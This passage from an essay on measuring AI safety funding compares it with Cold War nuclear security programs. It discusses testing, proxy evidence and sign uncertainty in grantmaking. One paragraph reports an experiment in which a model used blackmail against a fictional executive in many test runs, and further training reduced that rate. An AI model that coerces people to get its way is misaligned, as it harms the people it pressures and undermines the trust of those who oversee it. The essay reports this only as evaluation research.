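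The nuclear programs had similar trouble with targets, such as the Energy Department's count of secured buildings. The Anthropic team had a second, broader measure that could reveal flaws in the first, but outsiders had no such measure for most of the nuclear sites in Russia.

### Uranium and software

Uranium is in some ways much easier to manage than a model's weights. It exists in a limited amount, it stays where people put it, and a team can weigh it and fly it out of the country, as the Americans did at Ulba. When someone copies a model's weights, the original stays in place and an inventory shows nothing missing. In this respect a stolen model is more like a weapons scientist's knowledge than like uranium, and the programs for weapons scientists had the weakest measures.

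Some of the papers Hatz reviews therefore propose controlling the advanced chips that AI developers need, as governments control bomb material. Chips are physical objects that few companies make, but they are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Controls may also achieve little once somebody has released the weights of a finished model. Hatz reports that this danger has no direct nuclear parallel.

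The danger of uranium was also beyond dispute. Senators in 1991 could disagree about the chance of a theft, but everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima. People disagree about both the chance of an AI catastrophe and what it would look like. Berger and Oehlsen see more agreement than before, and note that the heads of leading AI companies have called for making the risk a global priority. They still describe substantial disagreement among experts about the future of AI and how policy might change the risks.

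AI also has no close equivalent to scrapping a missile. Lawfare points out that a country that disarms can spend the money on housing or schools, while AI is useful for such civilian purposes. A government or company that gives up a powerful model therefore gives up those benefits too. Measures for AI will mostly concern how safely people use something they intend to keep, so they will resemble the measures for guarded uranium more than the count of destroyed silos.

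Another difficulty is that AI evaluations can go out of date quickly. A good fence in 2001 was probably still good in 2006, but an evaluation applies to one version of a model, and a successor with new abilities may arrive within months. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training methods that work now might become less effective on more capable models, although they have not yet seen this happen.

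AI researchers also have a large advantage over the evaluators of Nunn-Lugar, because they can run the same test a thousand times. If the model never fails and the runs are independent, they can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate in such situations is below 0.3 percent. Nuclear analysts would need thousands of years without an attack to rule out a small risk of one with similar confidence. But the AI result applies only to situations like the ones tested, and a failure rate of 0.3 percent could still mean 3,000 failures in a million tasks.

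AI researchers can also observe something close to the counterfactual. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how they should behave, then put them through identical later training. The models could end up with different values because of the documents. Kutasov and colleagues compared versions of a smaller model with and without early training on Claude's constitution, and found that the benefit of that training lasted through later training.

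AI researchers can also observe many failures. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a model used blackmail in 65 percent of test runs before the new training and 19 percent afterwards. Only a handful of kilogram-scale uranium thefts are known, far too few to measure an improvement of that size. But frequent small failures are a good guide to rare catastrophic ones only if they have the same causes, and nobody has shown that a model that blackmails a fictional executive in tests is more likely to cause a disaster.

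These advantages belong mainly to technical work on models. The effect of a grant for a policy institute or a treaty proposal is hard to measure for the same reason as the effect of the 1991 Harvard study, because researchers cannot replay events without it. Much AI policy work also lacks the tangible results that let GAO's auditors confirm the work on missiles.

### Should funders act on proxy evidence?

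Muehlhauser defended doing so on the grounds that a few grants could achieve enough to make up for many that achieve little, an approach Open Philanthropy calls hits-based giving. He conceded that the organization might never fund anything in AI policy as valuable as the work behind Nunn-Lugar, but thought the stakes justified trying.

Another reason to act early is that delay can be dangerous. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* explains this as a choice between acting too slowly to protect people and acting without enough technical understanding. The senators faced the same choice in 1991 and acted. A funder who insists on a direct measure of prevented catastrophes will never get one, and will find out that the risk was real only if the catastrophe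 happens.

Manifund is a charity that lets selected individuals give out its money. Its *Regranting in 2026* makes the bolder claim that a few successes can prove a program's value, because most of the value of giving comes from a few grants. Its leading example is the $143,000 that four people granted in August 2023 to start a research group called Timaeus. The group later merged with another, Resolution, and won $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant.

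This is good evidence that Manifund's grantmakers spotted a group that a much larger funder came to value, but weak evidence that AI became safer, because the later grant is an input based on another funder's judgment. It also doesn't show whether someone else would have funded the group's start a few months later if Manifund had not. Soskis asked the same question about the Harvard study.

The strongest reason for caution comes from Muehlhauser himself. He observed that in AI policy it is often unclear whether reaching a goal would help or do harm, a problem he calls sign uncertainty. Stricter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or they might shift development to countries with lower standards. Muehlhauser gives an example with two grants of $1 million:

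| | Chance of +100 units of benefit | Chance of no effect | Chance of −100 units | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grant | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40 units |
| Second grant | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units |

Both grants succeed equally often, so a funder who looked only at successes could not tell them apart. If the second grant's chance of harm rose to 40 percent, its expected benefit would be zero, but its successes would look the same. A few successes therefore cannot prove the value of a program whose failures might do damage. Break-even analysis has the same flaw when the analyst calculates only how much a program must reduce the risk and ignores the possibility that the program might increase it.

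A badly chosen fence in Russia's security upgrades wasted money but seldom made uranium easier to steal. Safety work on AI can more easily increase the risk it is meant to reduce. In one model in Hatz's review, investment in safety could raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. Senator Wallop's complaint about fungibility also applies to AI. If a company would have paid for its own safety tests, a donor who pays for them frees the company's money to build a more powerful model.

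Founders Pledge, which advises donors, warns against treating regulators' legal duties as a proxy for safety, because duties without the means to carry them out produce "the appearance of safety rather than the substance". It still made five grants in the first half of 2026, some to help regulators run and compare tests of AI models and others to make the institutions that use those tests harder to dismantle.

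Proxy evidence, such as a count of papers or briefings, seems a good enough basis for paying for tests, since a disappointing test costs little and may correct a mistaken belief. It is a poor basis for a large grant toward a goal that might do harm. Before the work starts, a funder can also ask for a baseline, a comparison group, and a test that the people doing the work will not see.

Berger and Oehlsen describe a related habit that is somewhat uncomfortable for a funder. Their organization supported two groups that reached opposite conclusions about whether language models make biological attacks easier. One found that the models could help untrained people develop pathogens, and the other found no substantial increase in risk. The organization also ran an essay contest to test its own views on AI risk and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged them.
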